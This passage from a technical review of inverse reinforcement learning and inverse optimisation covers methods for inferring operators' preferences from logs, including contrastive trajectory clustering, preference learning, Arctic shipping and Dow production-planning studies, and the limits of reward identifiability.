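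*M* = (1/2*w*) Σ [ *A*ᵢⱼ − η *d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ/2*w* ], summing over all pairs *i*, *j* in the same group

*A*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between trajectories *i* and *j*, *d*ᵢ is the total strength of *i*'s links, and *w* is the total for the whole graph. The formula gives higher scores to groups with more internal links than chance would produce. The resolution, η, controls how fine the groups are. Suppose six shifts form two triangles joined by a single link, and all seven links are equally strong. As one group they score 1 − η, and as two groups, one for each triangle, they score 6/7 − η/2. Two groups therefore score higher than one when η exceeds about 0.29.

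The resolution thus largely replaces the number of groups as the setting to choose. To choose it without knowing the correct groups, the program tries many combinations of *k* and η and keeps the division that changes least when these settings shift slightly. It also discards as noise any group with less than 2% of the trajectories, which could remove the few emergency shifts from an operator's log.

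Mone and colleagues tested CoMI-IRL on five simulated robots. The demonstrators were policies trained by reinforcement learning, not people. Each arm had six goals, and each of the other robots had three (moving forwards, moving backwards and staying balanced), with 100 demonstrations per goal. The main competitor was Ess-InfoGAIL, a later version of InfoGAIL that needs the number of groups and a few labelled demonstrations of each. Another was k-means, a standard method that sorts data into a chosen number of groups around central points. The table uses the same 0-to-1 matching score as the earlier encoder tests:

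| Robot | CoMI-IRL | k-means on raw trajectories, right number | Ess-InfoGAIL, right number | Ess-InfoGAIL, two wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-jointed arm | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.53, 0.54 |
| Pushing arm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.74, 0.62 |
| Walking robot | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.36, 0.34 |
| Hopping robot | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58, 0.42 |
| Running robot | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.62, 0.35 |

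CoMI-IRL always scored at least as well as the other methods, and the last column shows how much a wrong guess at the number of groups can lower the score. The encoder mattered little on the pushing arm and the hopping robot, where k-means also found the groups perfectly. On the two-jointed arm, CoMI-IRL found the twelve groups described earlier instead of the six that Mone and colleagues had built into the data. On a second score that penalises such splits more heavily, it was only slightly ahead of Ess-InfoGAIL there, at 0.63 against 0.57.

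Better groups led to smaller gains in the rewards themselves. Mone and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the true one with the EPIC distance, which ignores differences that don't affect which policy is best. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1. The table gives the better result of GAIL and AIRL where a method could use either:

| Robot | CoMI-IRL | k-means, right number | Ess-InfoGAIL, right number |
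|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing arm | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Running robot | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Hopping robot | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Walking robot | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

CoMI-IRL's rewards were closer to the true rewards than Ess-InfoGAIL's on all four robots, but it never beat k-means by a statistically significant margin. On the pushing arm, where the grouping was perfect, the distance between its rewards and the true ones was still 0.34. That error must come from fitting a reward to each group, a step that a log with a single aim would also need.

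On the two-jointed arm, the extra groups made the individual rewards worse. Their average distance was 0.71, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL, because each reward penalised the other elbow position, which the true reward ignores. When Mone and colleagues paired the two rewards for each target and took the higher value at every point, the distance fell to 0.54. They could do this because they knew which groups shared a target. For a plant, someone would have to judge whether two groups of shifts have different aims or only different habits.

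CoMI-IRL can also add new behaviour without retraining from scratch. It trains the encoder further on old and new trajectories together, with a penalty for moving the old encodings. It then finds the old groups again and records the centre and spread of each. New trajectories close to an old centre join that group, and the rest form new groups with their own rewards. Mone and colleagues held back half of each arm's goals and one behaviour of each other robot, then added them later. The arms had the expected number of groups, but the other robots had four or five instead of three. Every trajectory added later in these tests showed new behaviour, whereas most new shifts at a plant would repeat old behaviour.

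Grouping by behaviour has a deeper problem when the machine changes, because the same preferences can then produce different behaviour. Before the vent, an operator who gives a hot hour a weight of 2 cools 69% of the time. With the vent, the same operator cools 48% of the time, as often as someone without the vent who gives a hot hour a weight of 1. Grouping by how often people cool would therefore split one person's shifts and combine two people with different preferences. A method that sorts trajectories by reward can avoid this if it has the right dynamics for each period. An analyst using CoMI-IRL would first have to divide the log at each equipment change. *ConTraIRL* (2026) is one attempt to use contrastive encodings to learn rewards that carry over to changed conditions.

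Mone and colleagues call for a user study with real-world data, where differences may be subtler.

### Using similarity as the reward

CoMI-IRL uses encodings only to form the groups. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) introduces SARA, a method that computes the reward directly from the encoding. SARA needs one set of trajectories that people preferred and another that they did not. These sets usually come from pairwise comparisons, which SARA splits up so that each trajectory keeps only its own label.

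One network encodes each trajectory, and a second combines many encodings into a single vector. In each round of training, the program divides the preferred trajectories at random into two subsets, does the same with the others, and turns each subset into a vector. A contrastive loss similar to InfoNCE pulls the two preferred vectors together and pushes them away from the other two. At the end, the program combines the whole preferred set into one vector, *z*\*. The reward at time *t* is the cosine similarity between *z*\* and *zₜ*, the encoding of the trajectory so far:

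*rₜ* = cos(*zₜ*, *z*\*)

The vector *z*\* is a kind of average in which the network learns how much weight to give each trajectory. This is meant to limit the damage from wrong labels. In a Bradley–Terry model, a wrong label pushes the reward in the wrong direction, most strongly where the model is most confident. If the model's reward for trajectory A is 2 higher than for B, a label favouring B changes the reward e², or about 7.4, times as strongly as one favouring A. In SARA, a mislabelled trajectory is one member of a large set, and the network can learn to give it little weight.

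Rajaram and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks with 100 to 500 labelled pairs each, and deliberately flipped some labels. They then trained policies offline on the resulting rewards. The table shows results averaged over the six tasks for SARA and for Preference Transformer, a reward network trained with the Bradley–Terry model. The correlations are between learned and true rewards at individual steps.

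| Labels flipped | Policy score, SARA | Policy score, Preference Transformer | Correlation, SARA | Correlation, Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 78 | 77 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 78 | 77 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| 20% | 78 | 67 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 71 | 61 | 0.20 | −0.08 |

SARA's policies hardly changed until 40% of the labels were wrong. When Rajaram and colleagues removed the step that combines trajectories into sets, the score on one hopping task with 20% wrong labels fell from 83 to 64, so that step seems to provide much of the protection against wrong labels. They do not recommend SARA as a replacement for Bradley–Terry models when the labels are good.

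However, the policy scores are a poor guide to whether the learned reward is right. Policies trained on the true reward averaged only 76, less than SARA's 78, and Preference Transformer reached 67 with a reward that was almost unrelated to the true one. The correlations are more informative, and SARA's correlation averaged less than 0.5 even with perfect labels.

An operator's log doesn't record which trajectories anyone preferred. Supervisors could mark shifts as good or bad, which is less work than comparing them in pairs. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026), which also bases rewards on distances between encodings, found that its encoder separated expert from poorer behaviour without labels. Someone would still have to identify the expert group.

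SARA also has the problem of mixed aims, because it represents everything people preferred with a single vector. Suppose good shifts come in two kinds whose encodings are at right angles, and *z*\* lies midway between them. Each kind then gets a reward of 0.71, while a compromise that nobody chose gets 1. Rajaram and colleagues suggest training on separate categories, such as "preferred-fast" and "preferred-slow", but have not tested this.

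### Learning from failed runs

Logs also contain failures, such as ruined batches and emergency shutdowns, and most IRL methods have no use for them. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, train a reward network on successful and failed runs together. The name is short for time-weighted contrastive reward learning, but there is no trajectory encoder, and "contrastive" refers to the opposite labels of the two kinds of run. The network learns to predict *w*(*t*) for a state reached at step *t* of a successful run and −*w*(*t*) for a state reached at step *t* of a failed one, with

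*w*(*t*) = 1 − ( 1 − (e^(α*t*) − 1)/(e^(α*T*) − 1) )^*t*

where *T* is the length of the run and α sets how sharply the weight rises. With ten steps and α = 0.5, the weight is 0.02 at step 2, 0.33 at step 5 and 0.97 at step 8. The idea is that a run becomes more likely to have reached its goal, or to have passed the point of no return, as it goes on. States that occur equally often in both kinds of run, at similar times, end up near zero.

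The method starts with only successful demonstrations. The policy then trains in a simulator, and its failed attempts serve as negative examples. On eight simulated tasks, the method matched or beat six others. In a maze with hidden dead ends, its average return was 253, compared with 196 for the next-best method, and it found a shortcut that was not in any demonstration. When constant labels of +1 and −1 replaced the weights, it learned more slowly and ended with lower returns.

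A plant's archive of failed batches could in principle supply the negative examples without a simulator. But the weights are based on the assumption that the states nearest the end matter most. If a wrong setting in the second hour ruins a batch and the operator spends the last three hours trying to save it, the program gives the lowest rewards to the rescue attempt. The analyst also has to define failure. Where a task has no clear success or failure, Li and colleagues classify runs by their total true reward, which an analyst of preferences doesn't have.

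### Contrastive preference learning

Contrastive preference learning trains a policy from people's comparisons without building a reward model, so it serves a different purpose from contrastive trajectory encoding despite the similar name. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) ask people which of two short segments is better, as in RLHF. They assume that people judge a segment by its regret (how much worse its actions were than the best ones available) rather than by its total reward.

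In the example plant, the two assumptions can predict opposite preferences. Suppose clip C shows a hot hour with cooling, which has a reward of −3, and clip D shows a normal hour with waiting, which has a reward of 0. If people judge by total reward, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that they choose D 95% of the time. But cooling was the right decision in C, while waiting in D was a mistake that lowers long-run reward by 0.8. If people judge by regret, the model predicts that they choose C 69% of the time.

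For an operator who follows a soft policy, the regret of an action is the negative of its log-probability, up to a scale factor α. Hejna and colleagues can therefore write the probability of each answer in terms of the policy alone:

Pr(A preferred to B) = exp *S*(A) / ( exp *S*(A) + exp *S*(B) ), with *S* = Σ γ^*t* α log π(*aₜ* | *sₜ*)

Training adjusts π to make the recorded answers likely. The loss is contrastive, with the preferred segment as the positive and the other as the negative. With ranked lists of segments, it becomes InfoNCE.

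The method beat a strong reward-based alternative on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks with computer-generated answers when each segment appeared in one comparison. With camera images as input, it trained 1.6 times as fast and had less than a quarter as many parameters. Results were mixed in tests with 100 or 500 real human answers. The method scored 109 on one hopping task, where the reward-based method scored 89, but it scored 48 on one walking task, where the reward-based method scored 72. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who supplied the walking answers followed a fixed rule that did not match the regret model.

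The method needs comparisons, which operators' logs do not contain. Like a cloned policy, its policy for the example plant would also keep cooling after engineers fitted the vent, until someone collected new comparisons.

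## Tests on real records from ships and a chemical plant

Most of the experiments described so far used simulators with known rewards, so researchers could compare the reward a method learned with the true one. Logs from working ships and plants contain no true reward, so researchers can only check whether a learned reward predicts decisions left out of training, whether plans made with it resemble real ones, whether a new controller trained on it behaves sensibly, and whether operators recognise their own preferences in the reward.

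*Inverse Optimal Planning for Air Traffic Control* (Tolstaya, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2019) reports an early test of maximum-entropy IRL on three days of arrivals at Seattle–Tacoma airport. Tolstaya and colleagues divided the airspace into cells by position, altitude and heading, and gave each cell a cost. A planning program searched for the lowest-cost path between the start and end of each recorded approach. Training then lowered the cost of cells on the real path and raised the cost of cells on the planned one. A separate penalty kept planes apart. The test measured how closely paths resembled the real ones, and the planned paths came closer than the shortest paths did. Tolstaya and colleagues left tests in a realistic traffic simulator to future work.

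Resemblance to real traffic is a weak check on these costs, because the program can learn the usual arrival routes without learning why controllers use them. Every cell starts with a high cost that falls only where planes flew, so a cell with no flights keeps its high cost whether it is dangerous or just unneeded.

### One reward for all ships, or one for each

In their August 2026 study of Arctic shipping, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues applied several checks to the same learned rewards. They mainly wanted to find out whether a model predicts better when each ship has its own latent context. The data cover 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers between July and October, from 2016 to 2024. Positions come from Automatic Identification System (AIS) radio signals, which ships broadcast to report their location.

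The researchers mapped the voyages onto hexagonal cells, each about 7 km wide. At each step, a ship either stays in its cell or moves to one of up to six neighbours. The state has 20 features: five describe wind, waves and ice, six describe the ship's location and destination, and nine are fixed facts about the ship from a vessel register.

The ship experiment compared a linear reward, a neural reward trained with a variant of AIRL, and a neural reward with latent context, trained with PEMIRL. The last model infers each ship's context, a set of eight numbers, from three of that ship's voyages. The two neural models had the same network design and training budget and learned from the same 1,000 voyages, so only the context differed. The test set contained 41 ships absent from training, and the voyages used to infer their contexts were not scored.

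| Reward | Average log-probability, each decision weighted equally | Average log-probability, each ship weighted equally | Typical probability of a ship's actual move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1.76 | −1.85 | 16% |
| Neural | −1.49 | −1.44 | 24% |
| Neural with latent context | −1.62 | −1.62 | 20% |

The last column converts the ship-weighted averages back into probabilities. A random choice among the available moves would give about 15%. Weighting each ship equally, the neural reward raised the likelihood of the recorded moves by 50.9% over the linear one, and adding latent context lowered it by 16.5%. (The figure of about 30% given earlier for the neural reward weights each decision equally.)

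Studies of latent context often compare it only with a linear reward. Here, that comparison would have shown a gain of about 26%, which a reader could easily have attributed to the context rather than to the neural network that produced it.

Much of the neural reward's advantage came from avoiding extreme failures. For one ship, the linear reward gave the actual moves a typical probability of 0.6%, compared with 22% for the neural reward. The three models ranked in the same order on voyages from later months. In the ice-free Gulf of St. Lawrence, the neural reward's gain shrank to 8.5%, and latent context still lowered the likelihood, by 12.8%. That test used a single training run and fewer features.

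### What the latent context contained

The ships behaved differently from one another. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues described each voyage by its straightness, rate of turning, average speed, variation in speed and time spent loitering. A ship's identity accounted for 33% of the variation in these measures.

The variance between ships, divided by the variance among each ship's own voyages, was 2.47 for average speed, but only 0.14 for straightness and 0.38 for turning. A ratio above 1 means that ships differ from one another more than a single ship's voyages do. The ships therefore followed paths of similar shape at different speeds.

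Even the differences in speed could be explained by the routes the ships sailed. When the researchers subtracted the route's average from every voyage on 82 routes with at least three voyages each, the ratio for speed fell from 3.66 to 0.44, and the ratio for all measures together fell from 1.03 to 0.23. Ships cross the same waters quickly when the water is open and slowly when the ice is heavy, so a ship that usually sails an icy route looks like a ship with a cautious master.

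The same thing could happen in a plant. Suppose two operators both cool in 80% of hours with warm feedstock and 40% of hours with cold feedstock. If one has warm feedstock three-quarters of the time, that operator cools in 70% of hours overall. If the other has it a quarter of the time, that operator cools in 50%. The difference disappears when the analyst compares hours with the same feedstock, though it looks like a preference in the overall rates.

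Subtracting averages can also remove real preferences. The 82 routes had only about four voyages each. If one ship made most of the voyages on a route, the route's average would include that ship's habits, and subtracting it would hide them.

Changing the latent context alone altered the model's reward about 60% as much as changing the state and action did. But the context largely repeated information the model already received in the state. A linear regression on the context accounted for 63% of the variation in the state's nine fixed facts about each ship.

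The researchers then hid those nine facts. They had registered in advance the hypothesis that latent context might make up for them, but it did not. With each ship weighted equally, the shared neural reward scored −1.38 and the one with latent context scored −1.57. The context now accounted for only 14% of the variation in the hidden facts.

These results could mean either that the ships' masters had no hidden preferences that affected their routes or that the method could not find them. In a further test, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues generated artificial voyages by ships that each had one of two hidden styles, which favoured different compass directions. Knowing the true style would have raised the likelihood by about 14% over a shared policy. The latent-context model still did worse than the shared neural reward, and a classifier using its contexts could identify the style no better than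 chance. This test had one training run and ten test ships, but it makes a failure of the method hard to dismiss, so the Arctic result is weak evidence against hidden preferences.

### A diagnostic for hidden differences

Vaidheeswaran and colleagues turn their checks into a diagnostic for deciding whether a log calls for latent context. The version below adds the second and sixth steps, which address weaknesses in their own data:

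1. Describe each trajectory with a few simple measures, and compare the variation between operators with the variation within each operator's record.
2. Check that the measures that differ depend on actions the reward model covers. In the Arctic study, ships differed mainly in speed, but the model predicted only direction.
3. Subtract the average for each set of visible conditions, such as the route or feedstock, and compare again. Use conditions that several operators have faced. If little variation between operators remains, start with one shared reward that receives those conditions as inputs.
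4. If variation remains, train a latent-context model and a shared model of the same size, and compare them on operators left out of training.
5. Test whether a simple regression can predict visible facts from the learned context.
6. Add a known hidden difference to artificial trajectories, and check that the method finds it.

The study did not test contrastive encodings, but the same steps apply to them, because an encoding can also repeat visible facts, such as a voyage's route and ice conditions. In the fourth step, the analyst would compare a separate reward for each group of encodings with one shared reward. In the fifth, the analyst would try to predict the visible facts from the encodings.

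### Different measures favour different models

The linear reward predicted single moves worst but produced the most realistic complete routes. When the same procedure generated routes for both rewards, the greatest distance between a generated route and the real one averaged 45.6 km for the linear reward and 947 km for the neural reward. But the linear reward's routes averaged only 77% of the correct length. In six examples that the researchers mapped, these routes followed the right corridor but never reached the destination.

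For a third measure, Vaidheeswaran and colleagues froze each reward and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The table shows how often that policy reached the destination within 512 steps and how accurate each model was on single decisions. State-only AIRL, the standard form, has a separate shaping term that the neural reward in the main comparison lacked.

| Model | Average log-probability per decision | New policy reached destination |
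|---|---|---|
| Random moves | −1.90 | 9% |
| Linear reward | −1.76 | 18% |
| Neural reward with latent context | −1.62 | 59% |
| Neural reward | −1.49 | 59% |
| State-only AIRL | −1.43 | 81% |
| GAIL | −1.38 | 62% |
| Behavioural cloning | −1.26 | No reward to train on |
| Best cloned sequence model | −0.82 | No reward to train on |

The sequence model predicted decisions best by a wide margin, giving the actual move a typical probability of 44%. Earlier moves in the same voyage were evidently more useful for prediction than a context inferred from the ship's other voyages.

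The policy trained on the linear reward reached the destination on at most 38.5% of voyages. Further training made it worse because it learned to loiter, since arriving ends the reward. For example, at the study's discount factor of 0.99, a policy that stays for all 512 steps in a cell with a reward of 0.1 per step earns a discounted total of nearly 10.

Reaching the destination is a fairly easy test, however, because a reward based only on getting closer would probably pass it. The policies trained on the neural rewards also took less direct routes than the real ships. Their success in reaching the destination is therefore little evidence that the rewards weigh ice against distance as the ships' masters did.

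### Inferring the objective behind a plan

Some operators decide on a whole plan at once, such as a production schedule for the coming weeks. Inverse optimisation treats each recorded plan as a solution to an optimisation problem with known constraints and an unknown objective, and infers the objective. It needs no transition probabilities, but the analyst has to write down every constraint that limited the plan.

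Research in the early 1990s looked for costs that made a single decision exactly optimal. Later methods accept many imperfect decisions. A common way to score candidate objectives is the suboptimality loss, which *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information* (2015) introduced. If *C*(*x*) lists the cost terms of plan *x*, the loss for weights *w* is

loss(*w*) = Σ [ *w* · *C*(*xᵢ*) − min *w* · *C*(*x*) ]

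where *xᵢ* is the operator's plan on occasion *i*, and the minimum covers every plan that was possible then. The loss is zero if every recorded plan was the best available under those weights.

The four shifts at the example plant show a weakness of this loss. They contain eleven coolings and one wait, and the temperature at the end of each shift counts. Cooling has a fixed cost of 1, and a hot hour has a cost of *h*. If *h* is at least 1, constant cooling is a best plan, and it costs 3. Three of the shifts follow it exactly, and the fourth costs 2 + *h*, so the total loss is *h* − 1. If *h* is below 1, constant waiting is the best plan, and the total loss is 11(1 − *h*). The loss is therefore smallest at *h* = 1, where every possible plan costs 3 and the operator has no reason to prefer any of them.

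Maximum-entropy IRL estimated 3.4 from the same shifts because it treats a rare wait as a mistake by an operator who usually prefers to cool. With the suboptimality loss, a single unexplained wait lowers the estimate to 1, no matter how many shifts of constant cooling the log contains.

The review *Inverse Optimization* (2021) notes that suboptimality losses often lead to problems a computer can solve, but lack statistical properties. *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data* (2015) warns that estimators without one such property, consistency, may predict poorly even with a lot of data. *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* (2025) proposes an alternative loss, which outperformed existing methods in the paper's experiments on noisy decisions.

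### Production planning at Dow

In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the suboptimality loss to study planners at the chemical company Dow. The plant makes eight products on a single production unit, always in the same order, and one pass through the products is called a cycle. The planners decide how many batches of each product to make before switching to the next. They regularly revise the plan as new orders arrive, so they carry out only the first part of each version.

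Dixit and colleagues knew the plant's constraints but not the planners' objective. They interviewed a planner and drew up seven candidate terms:

- the cost of holding stock
- stock below the desired range when production of a product starts, and stock above it
- stock below the desired range when production of a product ends, and stock above it
- cycles that are shorter or longer than desired
- gaps in production

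The researchers left out some other objectives for confidentiality. The data were 70 past plans, each covering 200 time periods, made by several planners whom the researchers treated as one person. The program learned from 50 plans and predicted the other 20. The researchers repeated this with five random splits.

The program fits the weights with a loop similar to Abbeel and Ng's, but instead of policies it collects plans that cost less than the planners' own. With seven terms, the fitting took about 50 minutes.

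The learned weight on holding stock was zero. The weights on shortages were much larger than those on excess stock, and those on cycle lengths and production gaps were also fairly large. A model that counted only the cost of holding stock predicted much lower stock levels than the planners chose. Adding the four terms for desired stock ranges reduced the prediction error on the test plans, and adding the last two terms reduced it further.

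The errors were larger later in the plans, so Dixit and colleagues let the weights change over four successive periods. The weight on having too little stock at the start of production decreased over the course of a plan, while the weight on cycle lengths increased. This change improved predictions, and letting the weights also differ between products improved them further.

The researchers then turned the weights into eleven statements about how planners decide and asked an expert planner about them. The planner's answers supported nine, including the surprising one that planners do not consider holding costs directly. Instead, they manage stock by keeping it within the desired ranges.

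One of the two false statements was that planners pay more attention to stock at the end of a product's run than at the start. The planner said the start matters more, because there is still time to change what happens by the end. The model with changing weights also ranked the start higher, so the error probably came from assuming that priorities stay the same throughout a plan.

The other false statement was that planners weigh production gaps against keeping stock within its range. According to the planner, idling the plant rarely has any significant benefit, so this trade-off usually doesn't arise. The model had learned only a moderate penalty for gaps because the past plans contained a few short ones that nobody could explain. As with the single wait in the example plant, these exceptions made a strong preference look weaker.

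Asking the operator can reveal errors that predictive accuracy hides, but the nine confirmations are weaker evidence than they seem. The candidate terms came from a planner, and few planners would deny that consistent cycles or avoiding downtime are important. The expert had also already made the point about the start of production when rejecting the opposite statement. Dixit and colleagues do not know whether the weights for individual products match Dow's real priorities. A large weight on shortages of one product could mean that the product is important, or that the company's forecasts keep underestimating demand for it.

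### When the analyst leaves out a rule

The interview at Dow produced a list of terms for a weighted sum, but planners may also follow rules. In *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the analyst misses a rule. They simulated a planner who maximised the total return from 15 products at three facilities but never made more than five products at any facility.

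The analyst's model had three candidate objectives, but the planner was actually pursuing only total return. Without the five-product rule, the program gave all three a weight of 1.00. The planner kept passing up plans that looked better, and the program reduced the loss by choosing an objective that scored the plans nearly equally. When Holani and colleagues added possible limits on the number of products, the program gave total return a weight of 48.8, against 1.00 for each of the others. It also predicted new plans almost perfectly.

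Holani and colleagues found a similar rule in real delivery routes. Amazon's drivers tend to finish one group of neighbouring zones before starting another, even when a shorter route would switch back and forth. The researchers learned from 6,112 routes, predicted another 3,072, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0 means an exact match. Learning penalties for travel between zones improved the score from 0.063 to 0.057, and adding rules that rewarded staying within a group improved it to 0.053. Without the rules, the predicted routes crossed between the larger groups 24% to 32% more often than the real routes did.

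### Ice, whales and vessel speed

Where no operator is available to comment, the evidence for a learned objective can look stronger than it is. Pant, Fernandez and Sahoo (2026), in *Inverse Control Constrained Optimization of Vessel Speed Decisions Under Environmental Risk*, used the suboptimality loss to infer how vessel operators in the US Arctic balance the risks from ice against the risks to whales. Their data contain 14.3 million AIS records from 523 vessels between 2010 and 2019. The model treats each record as a separate choice of speed, *v*, that minimises

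(*v* − μ)²/2*c*₁ + θ_whale *D*(*v* + *v*²)/*c*₂ + θ_ice [ *Iv*² + *e*² ]/*c*₃

Here μ is the typical speed for that vessel in those conditions, *D* measures how likely the vessel is to encounter whales, *I* is the concentration of ice, and *e* is the amount by which the vessel exceeds a recommended safe speed. The constants *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ put the terms on similar scales. The weights θ_whale and θ_ice add up to 1, and each group of vessels has its own pair. The intervals in the table come from refitting the model to 300 random resamples of the data:

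| Vessel group | Weight on whales | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tugs | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| Cargo ships | 0.23 | 0.00 to 0.43 |
| Fishing vessels | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |
| Tankers | 1.00 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Cruise ships | 0.06 | 0.00 to 1.00 |

The speeds that the fitted model recommends have a correlation of 0.81 with the real ones. Pant and colleagues present this as strong agreement, but it reveals little about the operators' priorities. The model already contains a prediction of each vessel's speed, μ, which the researchers set to zero whenever the vessel reported that it had stopped. More than half of the speeds in the data are zero, and the model gets those right whatever the weights are.

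The weights also depend heavily on the form of the model. The *v*² in the whale term represents how a ship's noise increases with speed. When Pant and colleagues replaced it with *v*, nearly all the weight moved to whales, and when they used *v*³, nearly all of it moved to ice. They chose *v*² because it fitted best and gave the most plausible results. The typical speed μ also accounts for ice, so if operators usually slow down in ice, much of that caution is reflected in μ rather than θ_ice.

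Because the two weights must add up to 1, the model cannot represent operators who respond to neither risk beyond what is already in μ. If a group of vessels always kept exactly to its typical speed, the best fit would favour whichever penalty was weaker where those vessels sailed. A high weight on whales could therefore mean that a group met few whales.

Doubling the weight on whales changed the recommended speed by less than 0.1 knots on average in every vessel group, and in some groups the speed rose. Pant and colleagues conclude that whales play a secondary role in operators' decisions. But if such a large change in the weights hardly affects the model's speeds, the recorded speeds are also weak evidence about what the weights should be.

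## Which preferences a log can and cannot tell apart

More records help only if different reward functions lead to different behaviour, and in the Arctic speed study, different whale weights led to nearly the same behaviour. A reward function is identifiable from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out. A log of one operator running one machine, however long, almost never does this, even if the analyst knows exactly how the machine works.

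### Constants, scale and unvisited states

If the reward is zero everywhere, every action is equally good, so a perfectly consistent operator could have produced any log. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that any constant reward has the same effect. The problem is smaller if the operator follows a soft policy, which favours better actions but gives every action some probability. Such an operator would choose at random under a constant reward, which doesn't fit a log full of cooling. In a process that never stops, the log still can't reveal whether a constant has been added to a reward that already fits, because the constant raises the total for every course of action equally. In a task that ends, a constant can change behaviour, for example by encouraging a ship to loiter.

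A log also cannot determine the scale of the costs. Doubling both costs in the example plant leaves the best action unchanged. It makes a soft operator choose that action more consistently, but halving the rationality parameter, β, cancels this effect. A log with 69% cooling therefore fits costs of 2 and 1 with β = 1 and costs of 4 and 2 with β = 0.5 equally well. The theorems below assume β is known, although separating mistakes from preferences is itself a hard problem.

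A log also contains no evidence about decisions the operator never faced. For example, if constant cooling has always prevented heat from building up, the log can't show how the operator would respond to it. Cao and colleagues note that no method can recover the rewards of states that the operator cannot reach. Nor can a log determine the overall level of rewards in a state that the process leaves at once and never re-enters, such as a start-up phase. Adding the same amount to every reward in that state would not change any decision, because the process moves on whatever the operator does.

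### Potential shaping

Potential shaping can make a reward function look completely different while leaving behaviour the same. It assigns each state a number, Φ(*s*), called its potential, and changes the reward to

*r̃*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − γ Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) Φ(*s′*)

The operator gains the potential of the current state and pays the discounted potential of the next one. Along a trajectory, the extra terms add up to

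Φ(*s*₀) − γΦ(*s*₁) + γ[ Φ(*s*₁) − γΦ(*s*₂) ] + γ²[ Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₃) ] + …

Each amount subtracted cancels the amount added at the next step, so only Φ(*s*₀) remains. The operator's choices cannot affect the starting state, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Kang gives the corresponding proof for soft policies. Under the new reward, the action values are *Q*(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*). A soft policy depends only on the differences between action values in a state, so adding Φ(*s*) to all of them leaves the policy unchanged.

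In the example plant, suppose a normal hour has a potential of 10 and a hot hour has a potential of 12. The discount factor is 0.9, and there is no vent.

| State | Action | True reward | Potential gained | Discounted potential paid | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Cool | −1 | 10 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Normal | Wait | 0 | 10 | 10.8 | −0.8 |
| Hot | Cool | −3 | 12 | 9.0 | 0 |
| Hot | Wait | −2 | 12 | 10.8 | −0.8 |

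The new reward is 0 for cooling and −0.8 for waiting, whatever the temperature. It describes an operator who likes to cool and doesn't mind heat, whereas under the true costs the operator cools to prevent heat. In both cases, a perfectly consistent operator would cool every hour and a soft operator would cool 69% of the time, so no log from this plant, however long, can separate the two explanations.

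### What one policy leaves open

Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much ambiguity remains when the operator follows a soft policy. They take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function *v*(*s*) that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function then produces that policy with *v* as its value function:

*r*(*s*, *a*) = (1/β) log π(*a* | *s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *v*(*s′*)

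An unlimited log shows π but gives no information about *v*, so it determines the reward only up to a potential. According to Kang, the economists Magnac and Thesmar established essentially the same result for dynamic discrete choice models in 2002.

This result arises because the example plant has four unknown rewards, one for each combination of state and action, but the log supplies only two independent probabilities, the share of cooling in each state. Two numbers therefore remain free. One is a constant added to all four rewards. The other lets the penalty for a hot hour, *h*, and the cost of an hour's cooling, *c*, change together, so any pair with *c* = 0.9*h* − 0.8 fits the log.

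The feasible reward set contains every reward that fits the log. For a soft operator of the example plant, it consists of that line of pairs, with any constant added to the reward. For a perfectly consistent operator who always cools, the set is much larger and includes every pair with *c* no greater than 0.9*h*. Occasional lapses therefore make the log more informative, if they follow the assumed pattern.

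We can always set *v* = 0, which makes each reward equal to the log-probability of the action when β is 1. In the example plant, the rewards are then −0.37 for cooling and −1.17 for waiting, both 0.37 lower than the cooling-lover's. Every soft policy can therefore be explained by an operator who ignores the future and just likes the actions in the log. If an analyst allows only rewards of this form, IRL becomes behavioural cloning, which *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves for a common version of the method.

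Economists usually resolve this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor, in advance. In Rust's bus study, the anchor was replacing the engine. Kang calls fixing the anchor a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is reasonable for describing behaviour on the existing machine, but the analyst's explanation of that behaviour can still depend on the anchor. If an analyst of the example plant sets the reward for waiting to 0 in both states, the only reward that fits is a bonus of 0.8 for cooling, because this choice of anchor rules out a penalty for hot hours. It is safer to use a measured cost. If the electricity bill shows that *c* is 1, then *h* must be 2.

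### Evidence from changed conditions

A second log can settle what the first leaves open if the same preferences produced both and the machine behaved differently. In the table, every row fits the example plant's log before engineers fitted the vent, which makes waiting lead to heat only half the time. The rows differ in how often a soft operator would cool afterwards:

| Penalty for a hot hour | Cost of an hour's cooling | Cooling without the vent | Cooling with the vent |
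|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 (a bonus) | 69% | 69% |
| 0.89 | 0 | 69% | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 69% | 48% |
| 4 | 2.8 | 69% | 27% |

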